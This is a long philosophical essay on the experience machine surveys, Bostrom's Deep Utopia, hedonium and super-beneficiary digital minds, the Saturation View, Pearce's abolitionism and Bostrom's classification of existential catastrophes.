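The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this idea in a paper published in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that a stranger at the door tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program and offers to unplug them. The versions of the story differed in what the stranger said about their real life, and De Brigard gave each version to 24 students. When the stranger said nothing about it, 54 per cent chose to be unplugged. Only 13 per cent did when he said they were really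 in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did when he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

The groups were so small that the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. Still, it is striking that half of the last group turned down both reality and a fortune.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13 per cent as a sign of how far support for reality falls when people imagine that they are already in a machine. But that figure comes from the prison version, so it may also reflect a wish to avoid prison. The version that gave no details is a fairer comparison. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, the philosopher Dan Weijers (2014) put Nozick's original question to 79 other students, and 84 per cent chose reality. Support for reality was about 30 percentage points lower among the students who imagined starting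 in the machine and were given no details.

Some of that difference may be bias in the other direction. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, observes that the machine is the status quo in De Brigard's story, so the bias favours staying in it. If the bias were equally strong both ways, roughly 69 per cent of an unbiased group would choose reality, about half-way between the two results. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who left the machine would also lose their relationships, which could be a reason to stay unrelated to habit. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and dislike of risk may explain much of the reluctance to plug in.

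### The case of Boris

Weijers tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris has spent half of his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose one for the rest of his life, and afterwards he will forget the choice and believe he is in reality. Weijers told respondents to ignore the effects on Boris's family and society, and to say which choice would be best for Boris himself.

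Of 77 students, 55 per cent chose the machine for him. Only 16 per cent had accepted Nozick's original offer.

In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) broke down this rise of about 40 points. Removing distractions from Nozick's story added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12 more. Only the last change was aimed purely at status quo bias, but asking about a stranger may also have reduced it, since people may be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. On these figures, the bias accounts for between 12 and 24 points.

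About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine were distracted and gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as a fear that the machine wouldn't work properly. Some said that coming out every two years would be depressing. Others found the machine scary or unnatural, which Weijers put down to an overactive imagination. That seems a little unfair, since Nozick himself objected to living in an artificial reality.

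Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, conclude that the experiments defeat premises 2 and 3. Most people do not refuse once the scenario is free of confounding details, and the way their answers change with the status quo suggests that something other than the value of reality is influencing those answers. In his 2014 paper, however, Weijers concluded only that Boris's case gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

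### How much is reality worth?

Rowland explains why someone could choose the machine for Boris without being a hedonist. Suppose a person thinks that pleasure and contact with reality are both good for people. She should then prefer the machine whenever

extra pleasure in the machine > worth of contact with reality

Hedonism is the special case in which the right-hand side is zero. Boris's life in the machine would be vastly more enjoyable, so even someone who valued reality quite highly could recommend it. De Brigard's prison version has the same problem.

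To test whether people value reality at all, Rowland told 81 people he had recruited on Mechanical Turk that Boris would be just as happy, and live just as long, whether he chose reality or the machine. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. This objection seems to have a good reply. Rowland had anticipated it by asking respondents to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also presumably have split more evenly between the two boxes.

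The "freebie problem" is harder to answer. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose reality here, because Boris loses no pleasure and reality might be worth something. Rowland's result therefore shows that very few people are certain reality is worthless, but it does not show that people value reality highly. Weijers's students had to accept less pleasure for Boris to choose reality for him, and only 45 per cent did.

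Part of what people value may be the company of real people. In an online survey of 140 Americans, Weijers found that 42 per cent would accept a place in an experience machine. He asked another 101 people to imagine that all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own and would be permanently out of contact, and 68 per cent said they would accept. A hedonist could explain this too, since real life would be much less pleasant without friends and relatives.

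Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the tank with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. People may object more to losing touch with the world than to artificial happiness, or they may just find taking a pill less alarming than entering a tank.

All this assumes that people's choices reveal what they think is good for them. Stevenson (2018) argues in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that these choices instead reveal how people make trade-offs, in which case both sides have misread the surveys.

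In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble bases his case for hedonism on the "experience requirement", the principle that nothing can benefit or harm someone unless it affects what her experience is like. Many people find this obvious when they hear it. But Weijers says in a footnote that non-philosophers tend to contradict themselves when he asks about examples, such as whether an insult behind your back makes your life worse if you never feel its effects. The requirement also isn't enough to establish hedonism, because features of an experience other than its pleasantness might count too.

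### Machines that live our lives for us

Nozick wondered whether better machines could remove his objections. A "transformation machine" could make someone brave or witty before she entered the tank. A "result machine" could produce in the world any result she would have produced herself. He thought something would still be missing, and what disturbed him most about these machines was "their living of our lives for us".

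In a technologically mature civilisation, people with autopotency might be able to transform themselves, and artificial intelligence might be able to produce almost any result they wanted. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* asks what would be left for them to do.

Bostrom considers shallow redundancy, in which machines take over only paid work, the easier problem. According to Hammerton's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Bostrom proposes a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy such things as art, nature, games and conversation. Such a culture would change how people use their economic gains. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would by now hardly need to work, but Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that they work perhaps 25 per cent less and have spent most of their gains on consumption.

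Deep redundancy would extend to private life, perhaps even to bringing up children. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that machines could be such good parents that people would be "slightly harming" their children by doing the job themselves. There are a few exceptions, such as a child's drawing for her parents, which no machine could do better.

Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Having to pay the rent and brush one's teeth gives a life some of its shape. People in the post-instrumental condition would not face such demands, and might turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

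In the interview, Bostrom described a purpose as something worthwhile that a person has to work towards over time, using her abilities. The purpose problem is that if she could always get the same thing faster by asking a machine, it is hard to see why she should make the effort.

She wouldn't have to *feel* that her life was pointless. In his review of the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that a civilisation with this technology could give people an overwhelming sense of meaning by altering their brains. For a strict hedonist, that would solve the problem. Others would think the feeling was mistaken, much as Nozick's deceived artist is mistaken about her marriage.

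### Five defences

Bostrom has five defences against the charge that such a life would be empty. They build on one another, so readers who find one inadequate can go on to the next.

Bostrom starts with *hedonic valence*, or pleasure. Alexander imagines someone walking through the woods at sunrise, feeling as much joy as when her first child was born. He calls permanent bliss the worst case, since people could always fall back on it if they found nothing better. An experience machine could provide all of this pleasure.

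*Experience texture* is the rest of what an experience contains. A woman whose mind could grasp far deeper mathematics than anyone can now might take pleasure in understanding why a theorem is true. The machine could give her that experience, but it could also give her the same thrill from a flawed proof, so anyone who cares whether she has really understood something needs more than the experience.

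Profound truths and great art might eventually run out, but Bostrom says that smaller pleasures are renewable. In his example, a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be no worse than one she drank a century earlier.

*Autotelic activity* is activity that people value for its own sake, such as singing with friends. The friends wouldn't have a reason to stop just because a machine sang better. But the value depends on actually singing, not only on the experience of it, which answers Nozick's objection that people want to do things. Autotelic activity may not require the physical world, since two people who play chess in a simulation are really playing chess. A person in Nozick's tank, however, has chosen the experiences in advance and makes no moves.

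*Artificial purpose* comes from adopting a goal in order to have something to work towards. Nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole, and a player could easily carry it there, but the goal is to get it there with a golf club. People in utopia could similarly adopt goals that exclude help from machines. Pursuing such a goal requires real effort and the possibility of failure, so a recorded experience of winning would not be enough.

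Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If a computer knew a weightlifter's genes and the perfect training plan, it could predict exactly how much she could lift in two years. If everyone had a robot body, the person with the best one would win. These are serious worries about competitions, but somebody could still enjoy lifting a weight that a computer had predicted, and athletes could ban the predictions, just as golfers ban carrying the ball to the hole.

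Bostrom briefly suggests zones without utopian technology for people who think climbing Everest is worthwhile only if they might die. Alexander likes this idea best, although he asks what should happen when a climber falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue.

The last defence, *sociocultural entanglement*, is for people who want purposes they haven't simply made up. Suppose Anna wants Ben's wishes to come true, and Ben wants Anna to write the speech for his wedding herself. A machine might write a better speech, but it couldn't give Ben what he wants. Anna has a reason to make an effort, and that reason depends on Ben being a real person who cares what she does. In a solitary experience machine, she could have only the illusion of such a reason.

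An artificial version of this sounds silly, as when Alexander imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. He finds natural versions more convincing, such as keeping a religious fast or carrying out a dead grandmother's last request, which nobody can hand over to a robot. He still wonders how much of religion would be left if superintelligent people could work out which religion was true.

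### Why pleasure comes first but not alone

Bostrom puts pleasure first partly because he thinks people dismiss it too quickly. They picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress, and he suspects that many would change their minds if they could sample the pleasures that mature technology could offer. They might, but we would have the same reason to doubt their approval as we have to doubt the testimony of Paul's vampires. His other reason is that pleasure may be the most important single good. The surveys fit this reasonably well, since many people say they would give up reality for enough pleasure.

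Bostrom looks beyond pleasure because people may be able to add other goods without giving it up. The life of someone who enjoys contemplating beauty and playing games seems more attractive to him than the life of someone who feels equally good but does nothing. A reader can favor adding these goods without first deciding whether hedonism is true. They do no harm on a hedonist view as long as they don't reduce pleasure, and they may be a large part of what makes the life good if hedonism is false.

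Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring ancestors, keeping up traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there in the daytime but too faint to see. At present, the urgent need to prevent pain and injustice keeps people from noticing these values.

In his review on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suspects that these are mainly the values of people like Bostrom. People from other periods might have asked about honour, conquest or countless descendants, which Bostrom says little about in the book. Hanson expects future cultures to change a great deal, and he would rather know what far more capable beings would do than what someone like himself would do with their capabilities. That is a good reason not to treat the five defences as a forecast. But Bostrom is mostly asking what would be worth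 wanting, and a change in what people want does not by itself answer that.

Hammerton's criticism is more damaging. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning, so readers can't tell whether the exchange would be worthwhile. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, for example, holds that a meaningful life involves being oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which nobody could do if human effort were entirely redundant.

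Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate the good around them, and might do it better than we can. He develops a theory on which this can be enough to give a life meaning. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but observes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. The theory requires more than experience, because there has to be something good for people to appreciate.

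Bostrom says that we should look for the best trajectory and not the best state. Nozick had a similar thought about happiness over a lifetime. Imagine that one person's happiness rises steadily from 2 to 8 over 70 years, while another's falls from 8 to 2. Both lives contain the same total:

70 × (2 + 8)/2 = 350

Nozick thinks most of us would prefer a life in which happiness rises over time, even if it contained slightly less happiness in total. If he is right, adding up the happiness in a life leaves something out. This is a problem for people who want to maximise total happiness, but someone who thinks only experiences matter could accept that their order matters too.

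### When the theories give different advice

At present, the main theories of wellbeing have mostly the same practical implications. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that money, education and health are useful under all of them, but they expect this agreement to end once a civilisation can design new kinds of beings.

A technologically mature civilisation might fill the future with "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list view, that future could lose almost everything of value. The civilisation might instead create beings with rich lives full of striving, achievement, understanding and friendship. If only conscious experience matters, that could be a tremendous waste, because the same resources could have supported happiness machines. It could also create beings that got everything they wanted but felt very little. Their lives would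 be good on a simple preference-satisfaction theory, but on hardly any other view.

A civilisation with limited resources might then have to choose between more pleasure and more of other goods, and a mistake in either direction could be enormous.

The experience machine is only a partial guide to this choice. Boris has lived in reality, and the people who refuse Nozick's offer have friends and plans they would leave behind. A happiness machine would have no earlier life to lose and might never want anything except the bliss it already had. Its designers couldn't ask it beforehand what sort of life it would prefer, and if they built it to be content, its later approval would be little evidence that they had chosen well.

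## What optimising for very good experiences would mean

A mature civilisation might conclude that pleasant experience is worth more than anything else it could produce. Its engineers would then look for the arrangement of matter and energy that gives the most pleasure per unit of resources, usually called hedonium, and make as much of it as they could. An arrangement's value-efficiency is the value it produces per unit of resources.

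### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom about digital minds, coined "hedonium" in a blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He imagined computers that could run the nervous systems of animals on far less energy than the animals use. Hedonium would be hardware designed to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" would be the equivalent for pain. Some people use "utilitronium" as another word for hedonium. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, "utilitronium" can also mean whatever a utilitarian counts as ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

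Shulman expected by default, on grounds of symmetry, that the best pleasure hardware would produce as many units of pleasure per joule as the best pain hardware would produce units of pain. Anyone who thinks that pain takes less energy to produce should therefore give a reason.

Our worst pains seem far more intense than our best pleasures, but evolution may explain that. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an animal in a fire can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments. Starving takes weeks, and no single meal or mating affects those chances nearly as much per second. Extreme pain was therefore more useful for reproduction than extreme pleasure, and engineers designing digital minds would have no reason to copy the imbalance.

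This weakens the evidence against *H* = *D* but adds little evidence for it. Knutsson objects that nobody has said what the units are. We wouldn't know how to begin working out whether a joule could produce more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride. One could count just noticeable differences in pleasure, but a machine built to maximise that count might not feel especially good. He adds that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to design the hardware, which could be greater for pleasure even if running it took the same amount of resources.

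Knutsson also observes that hedonium maximises the *sum* of pleasure, not its intensity. If an experience twice as intense takes three times as much energy, the way to maximise the sum is to produce vast numbers of mild pleasures. So a civilisation that wanted the most pleasure might end up with no very good experiences.

### From hedonism to a universe full of one thing

Hedonism (with welfarism) makes pleasure the only thing of value, and the total view adds it up without regard to who has it. Suppose the civilisation has a fixed amount of resources, *R*, and divides it among various uses. If use 1 gets *r*₁ units and has value-efficiency *e*₁, and so on, then

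total value = *r*₁*e*₁ + *r*₂*e*₂ + …, where *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … = *R*

Each unit of resources moved from a use with efficiency 2 to a use with efficiency 5 adds 3 to the total, no matter how many units have already been moved. The civilisation should therefore move all its resources to the more efficient use. The largest possible total is *R* multiplied by the highest efficiency.

The total also grows with *R*, which gives the civilisation a reason to gather more resources. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) calls the result a "utilitronium shockwave", in which von Neumann probes would spread out at close to the speed of light and convert our galaxy, then its neighbours, then the whole local supercluster. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *No Easy Eutopia* that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On this arithmetic, an ideal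 society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was feasible.

The sum assumes that a use stays equally efficient at any scale. It also only ranks outcomes, so someone can agree that a universe of hedonium would be the best outcome and still think it wrong to do what is needed to bring it about.

Hedonism determines what the civilisation would copy, but the copying itself follows from more widely held assumptions, as MacAskill argues in *The Saturation View* (2026). His example starts with four very different people with wellbeing of 10, 9, 9 and 8. Raising them all to 10 would be an improvement, since some would gain and nobody would lose. If only the levels of wellbeing matter, that outcome is as good as having four exact copies of the best-off person, all at 10, so the four copies are better than the original four people. The argument works for any theory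 of wellbeing, as long as identical copies can have wellbeing.

### Why most uses might be nearly worthless by comparison

If hedonium were only 10 per cent more efficient than a pleasant ordinary life, a civilisation that ignored it would lose about a tenth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the gap to be much larger. They think value-efficiency is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are enormously better than nearly all the others. The best might be a planet that lasts for aeons, or a brief, simple moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

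Part of their case is that such distributions are common. Wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries all have fat tails, and the reports of ecstatic experiences suggest that the value of experiences may too. They also think an arrangement's value may be the product of its scores on many dimensions. If there are five, an arrangement that scores 0.9 on each is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and one that scores 0.5 on each is worth 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. The first is therefore about nineteen times as good overall, even though it is less than twice as good on each dimension.

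They also argue that uncertainty about the tail doesn't help much. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the best use is twice as good as a typical one or 10,000 times as good. The average is about 5,000, and nearly all of it comes from the extreme possibility.

That is a good reason to take a fat tail seriously, but it isn't evidence that one exists. The analogies are weak evidence too. Fortunes and cities grow partly because having more makes it easier to get more, and pleasure per joule needn't behave like that. Physics might impose a limit that many different designs can approach, and those designs would then be almost equally good. If pleasure does have a fat tail, other goods may have one as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that friendship, love and artistic achievement could also have very high ceilings, so people who reject hedonism can't assume that an ordinary pleasant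 future would be close to the best by their own standards.

### A hundred units of energy, spent three ways

Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of energy and three possible uses for it. (The numbers are invented.)

- A long, rich, human-like life costs 10 units. It contains 20 points of pleasure and 60 points of other goods, such as friendship and knowledge.
- An enhanced life costs 20 units. It contains 200 points of pleasure and 300 points of other goods.
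- A brief moment of simple bliss costs a hundredth of a unit. It contains 1 point of pleasure and nothing else.

A hedonist who holds a total view adds up all the pleasure. An objective-list theorist also counts the other goods, and in this case weights each point of them ten times as heavily as a point of pleasure.

The diversity view is similar to MacAskill's proposal but simpler. Each kind of experience adds 100*x*/(*x* + 100) to the value of the world, where *x* is the total pleasure of that kind, so no kind can add more than 100. The bliss is all of one kind. The human-like lives spread their pleasure evenly over 20 kinds and the enhanced lives over 50.

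| Use of all 100 units | Hedonism with the total view | Objective-list view | Diversity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 human-like lives | 200 | 6,200 | 182 |
| 5 enhanced lives | 1,000 | 16,000 | 833 |
| 10,000 moments of bliss | 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 |

Bliss comes first for the hedonist, second for the objective-list theorist and last on the diversity view.

The objective-list result depends heavily on the weight of 10. If a point of friendship counted the same as a point of pleasure, the enhanced lives would score only 2,500 and bliss would still score higher. The enhanced lives overtake bliss when the weight passes 6, and the human-like lives overtake it when the weight passes about 16. If the engineers could produce ten times as much bliss from the same resources, the enhanced lives would need a weight of more than 66 to overtake it. So to be safe from the fat tail, an objective-list theorist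 has to hold not only that other things matter besides pleasure, but also that pleasure without those other goods can add only a limited amount of value.

On the diversity view, the best plan is a mixture. If fractions of lives are allowed, spending about 3 units on bliss and 97 on enhanced lives gives 75 + 812 = 887, more than any of the three rows in the table. But valuing variety doesn't guarantee a place for humans. Human-like lives get no energy until the budget exceeds about 620 units, because below that each unit does more good elsewhere.

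The ranking also changes if the hedonist gives up the total view. Suppose a new life counts for its wellbeing minus a threshold of 5, and each moment of bliss is a separate life. The enhanced lives then score 975 and the human-like lives 150, but the moments of bliss score −40,000, because each is 4 points below the threshold.

### Replacing the people who are already here

Ten living people might already be using those 100 units. On the total view, replacing these people with the bliss would be a gain of 9,800 points.

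Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everybody to it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, once digital super-beneficiaries existed, a simple form of utilitarianism would require us to give them everything and "let humanity perish", unless humans were still useful to them.

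Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might come to have such strong claims. Several don't depend on an exotic theory of pleasure. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than we do, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom believe that experienced time is what counts, though the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats this as an open question.

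Other theories of wellbeing also allow for super-beneficiaries. On a simple preference-satisfaction theory, engineers could make minds that want only for a certain red button to be pressed at least once. On an objective-list view, a digital mind might sustain far more deep friendships than a human can, or start life with perfect moral motivation and never do anything wrong. We also don't know how large the most efficient minds would be. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the best plan is to build vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, the best plan is to build a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be an odd coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

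One of their routes is that software is easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that this confuses two things, since easy copying gives digital minds a strong claim as a group but doesn't make any individual better at benefiting from resources. The difference doesn't matter on the total view, but it does matter to people who compare claims one individual at a time, because for them a trillion modest claims may not add up to one enormous claim.

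Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts what share of digital wellbeing, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity. Many doubted that such minds could exist so soon, and some saw little commercial reason to build them. These doubts about timing have little bearing on what a technologically mature civilisation could do.

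A strict person-affecting view gives us no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and it gives us a reason not to create them if they would harm people who already exist. Agar opposed creating posthumans partly on such grounds. But once the new beings exist, they count like everyone else, so the view protects humans only before the new beings are created. Shulman and Bostrom also note that a strict version gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion most people can't accept.

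Rights might protect humans better, since many moral theories forbid taking one person's property because another would enjoy it more. But some ordinary principles would still harm humans if digital minds could copy themselves within minutes. If every copy had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment would soon be too small to keep a human alive. If every copy also had a vote, digital minds could outvote humans.

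### A split that gives both sides nearly everything

Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could work extremely well. They compare three policies:

- *A*: humans get all the resources.
- *B*: super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- *C*: super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as A, because total wealth would be far greater than it is now. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the human share under C is two million.

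This split works because most people's wants for themselves level off long before they own two million galaxies. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thought every galaxy should contain human-like lives, so it leaves much of the problem of moral trade unsolved.

The bargain would also be hard to sustain once super-beneficiaries vastly outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They recognise that designing minds to consent may be wrong, but reply that programmers have to give a new mind *some* preferences, and that a program may lack the natural default that a child has. They compare the human share to the support that societies give to other expensive minorities, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. This comparison is much better evidence that the arrangement could be fair than the minds'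 own approval, since they would have approved of whatever their designers chose.

### Whether a billion copies count a billion times

In the table, 10,000 identical moments of bliss are worth 10,000 times as much as one. But if two brains are in exactly the same state, it isn't obvious that there are two experiences rather than one experience in two places.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of Experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. The alternative, which he calls Unification, has the disturbing consequence that copying a brain in agony would add no agony, and so would apparently not be wrong. Bostrom also argues that if a computer has unreliable parts, or does some of its work in parallel, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. Engineers might therefore be unable to measure the bliss they had produced just by counting their machines.

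If Unification were true, a billion perfect copies of a blissful moment would be worth no more than one. But MacAskill, in his 2026 replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, points out that a tiny change to each copy, such as a different shade on some background object, would make it a new experience that counted in full. So a hedonist could still fill the universe with nearly identical blissful moments, and it would be just as monotonous as one filled with perfect copies.

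### Monotony

MacAskill developed the Saturation View with the philosopher Christian Tarsney to explain what is wrong with a universe filled with copies of the same experience. On their view, an experience adds less value when many similar ones already exist. A second copy adds almost as much as the first, but a universe of copies would have far less value than a varied one. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had earlier explored the value of diversity across lives in *Value Holism*.

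MacAskill asks you to imagine living for an extraordinarily long time and choosing between a wide range of wonderful experiences and repeating the single best one for ever, without ever getting bored. He thinks most people would choose variety. If variety makes one life better, he sees no reason why it shouldn't make a world better.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from this variety. *The Reified Referent* illustrates this with two beings in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither being has any reason to care which world they are in. The Saturation View nonetheless ranks the world with the massage higher, even though nobody experiences both rooms and could tire of the repetition.

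MacAskill replies that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world. If such claims are illegitimate, so is the view that art or nature has value beyond what it does for anyone's wellbeing. This is fair, but a strict hedonist already rejects those views and can reject MacAskill's claim too. His argument from a single life also has a gap. Someone who lives a varied life can remember its parts and care about its shape, but no one experiences the whole universe in that way. MacAskill answers that boundaries between people may not matter much morally, but that is a large claim to accept in order to keep the argument.

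A commenter also objected that if the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience may already exist somewhere in unlimited numbers, so nothing we did could add value, however many new kinds of life we created. The same commenter suggested a simpler way to avoid monotony: relationships may be good for people only if those people differ. The most efficient unit would then be a community rather than a moment of bliss. A civilisation might still copy an improved Earth over and over, but that sounds much less bleak than repeating a single moment.

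### Building the wrong thing

A civilisation with a false theory of consciousness could convert every galaxy within reach into machines meant to feel pleasure and produce none. Pearce thinks this would happen if the machines were ordinary digital computers. In *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), an interview with William Joy, he argues that such computers can't bind separate pieces of experience into a single mind, so even a complete emulation of a human brain would feel nothing. He admits that this is a minority view and says that experiments could settle it.

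*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility of digital minds that have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. A hedonist might make the opposite mistake and ignore them.

It is tempting to think that uncertainty of this kind would make a hedonist cautious. Suppose that enhanced lives certainly involve feeling but there is only a probability *p* that the bliss machines do. In the example, the machines have the higher expected value whenever

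10,000 × *p* > 1,000

which means whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. At 11 per cent, someone who maximises expected pleasure would spend all the energy on the machines, although they would probably feel nothing. She wouldn't even divide the energy between the two, because every unit moved to the machines raises the expected total.

A civilisation with plenty of time could study consciousness first, and it would lose little by waiting if its resources didn't run down meanwhile. But it could be hard to check whether a system has the intended experiences. A human-like mind can at least describe its experiences and answer questions about them. A computer the size of a sugar cube, built only to produce a moment of bliss, would have no parts for communicating, so the most efficient candidates might also be the hardest to test.

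### Raising the floor

Pearce's own aim is to abolish suffering in all sentient life, not to fill the universe with hedonium. His 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposes doing this with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Instead of pleasure and pain, animals and people would feel what he calls gradients of bliss. Degrees of pleasure would guide their behaviour, as in Bostrom's example of the hot stove. If a person's moods now range from −10 to +10, for example, her descendants' might range from +70 to +100.

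The gradients matter to Pearce because he thinks intelligence depends on sensitivity to better and worse, so a uniformly blissful mind would have no reason to do one thing rather than another and couldn't look after itself, let alone a galaxy. He also expects people to accept gradients more readily than uniform bliss, because someone whose usual mood has risen can keep her values, memories and friends, whereas hedonium made from her atoms wouldn't seem to be her. He finds this attachment to the self a little suspicious, since few people complain that an orgasm lasts too long or makes them lose their sense of personal identity.

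Pearce's best evidence is that a few people already live unusually happy lives. He mentions Jo Cameron, the woman from the Inverness case, who feels almost no pain or anxiety. But her burns show that pain helps protect people from injury. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* asks why animals evolved both pleasure and pain if one of them would have been enough, and finds no confident answer. Without one, it remains uncertain whether gradients of bliss could serve all the functions that pleasure and pain serve now.

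The programme wouldn't leave everyone as they are, either. When Joy asked whether human-like minds have a place in the future, Pearce said they don't, and that humans should be "reprogrammed or retired" along with the other animals. He fears that suffering will last at least several more centuries.

Pearce is a negative utilitarian who thinks morality is about preventing suffering, with happiness only as a tiebreaker. He still wants superhuman bliss, because he counts disappointment and boredom as suffering, and a life without any trace of them would have to be wonderful. Once suffering has gone, his view imposes no further duties. A classical utilitarian would still have to convert the happy civilisation into utilitronium, so Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism is potentially a greater threat to that civilisation than negative utilitarianism is.

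Critics usually reply that a negative utilitarian should want to end all life painlessly. Pearce thinks it would have been better if life had never evolved, but he says he has no plan to end it, and argues that only humans or their successors could relieve the suffering of wild animals. He has also suggested a compromise much like Shulman and Bostrom's, with utilitronium everywhere except for an island of intelligent, happy beings. He expects that most people wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium.

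### Suffering that bliss can't make up for

Many people who give priority to suffering would object even to turning the distant rocks into hedonium. Some share Knutsson's view that nothing feels better than being completely undisturbed, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* links this view to the idea that we act mainly to satisfy bothersome needs. On this view, hedonium would be no improvement on a lifeless rock, because it could at best be undisturbed, as the rock already is.

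Others accept that bliss is good but deny that it can compensate for agony. Pearce says he would always "walk away from Omelas", the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. On that view, a billion galaxies of hedonium would do nothing to justify the child's suffering.

The technology for hedonium could also produce dolorium, by malice or mistake. Suppose that *H* = *D*, that a fraction *q* of the hardware ends up producing pain, and that a unit of pain counts *w* times as much as a unit of pleasure. The project does more good than harm only if

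1 − *q* > *w* × *q*

If pain and pleasure have equal weight, up to half of the hardware could produce pain instead of pleasure before the project did net harm. If pain counts a thousand times as much as pleasure, the limit is about one part in a thousand. Someone like Pearce would set the limit at zero.

Shulman proposed distinguishing traditional utilitarians from people who give more weight to pain by asking how much hedonium they would require in exchange for accepting some dolorium. Knutsson replies that this conflates two disagreements, because someone who demands a lot of hedonium might give extra weight to pain or might just think that a joule can produce more pain than pleasure. Both views, like ordinary utilitarianism, give reason to guard against dolorium, so Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include measures against the mass production of misery, even if those measures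 somewhat disadvantage humans.

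## Why reaching maturity safely became Bostrom's priority

Only a technologically mature civilisation would have to choose between hedonium, enhanced lives and some mixture of the two. In his 2013 article, Bostrom concentrates on the earlier problem of how humanity could reach maturity without ruining its prospects. He classifies the ways humanity could lose its future by how they relate to maturity.

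### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

- *Human extinction* is a catastrophe of this kind if it happens before humanity reaches maturity. An engineered virus, for example, might spread unnoticed for a long time and then kill everyone who carried it.
- *Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse, recover and collapse again until the species finally died out.
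- *Flawed realisation* means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that irreparably loses most of the value it could have had. Machines that feel nothing might replace people and run a rich, capable economy with nobody there to enjoy it.
- *Subsequent ruination* means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials.

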